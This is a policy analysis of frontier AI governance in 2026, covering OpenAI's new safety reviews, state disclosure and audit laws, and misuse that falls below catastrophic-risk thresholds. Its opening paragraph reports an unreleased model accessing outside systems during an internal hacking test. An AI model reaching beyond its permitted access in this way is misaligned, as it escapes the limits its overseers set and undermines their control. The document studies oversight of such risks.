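In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened controls on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal hacking test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had changed its rules to introduce safety cases and require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The August incident involved a model's own actions, so the new reviews have to cover misalignment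 as well as misuse.

The Future of Life Institute had recommended in July that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff adopt a model widely. The new review before staff use appears to address this. The institute also recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. Even a careful safety case offers little protection if executives can ignore the reviewers' verdict. Outsiders would also need to see its argument and enough of the evidence to find mistakes.

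### State laws on frameworks, incidents and audits

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

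New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, which no earlier state law had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

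OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Most of the misuse that developers have found is far below that threshold. Neither Grok's millions of sexualised images nor the French-speaking activist's theft of party donors' records would meet it.

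Fraud can fall outside the threshold even when it is widespread. The fake dating personas that Anthropic discovered talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. If each person had lost $10,000, the total would be $250 million, a quarter of the $1 billion threshold. The losses would also be spread over thousands of separate frauds, and lost savings may not count as property damage.

Voluntary frameworks have a similar focus. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, whose capability thresholds concern dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves or automate AI research. Many specialised image generators and voice-cloning tools probably also fall below the size limits in California's law.

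Other laws cover some of what is missing, including the EU's ban on nudification systems and the British rules that Ofcom enforces. Without such laws, companies have less reason to spend money preventing everyday abuse. Bengio and colleagues use intimate images as an example of a market failure, because the victims are harmed and the developer is not.

The state laws could still improve the evidence on catastrophic misuse, because a shared reporting duty makes it harder for a company to keep a serious failure secret. But incident reports, like the companies' own threat reports, can cover only what the companies notice. The frameworks also vary in quality. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller ones sometimes lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

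Independent audits could check things that outsiders have to take on trust, such as whether filters run on all traffic. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. But annual audits may be too slow for the pace of releases. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in the five months to November 2026, so an auditor could finish examining one model's safeguards after most customers had moved to another.
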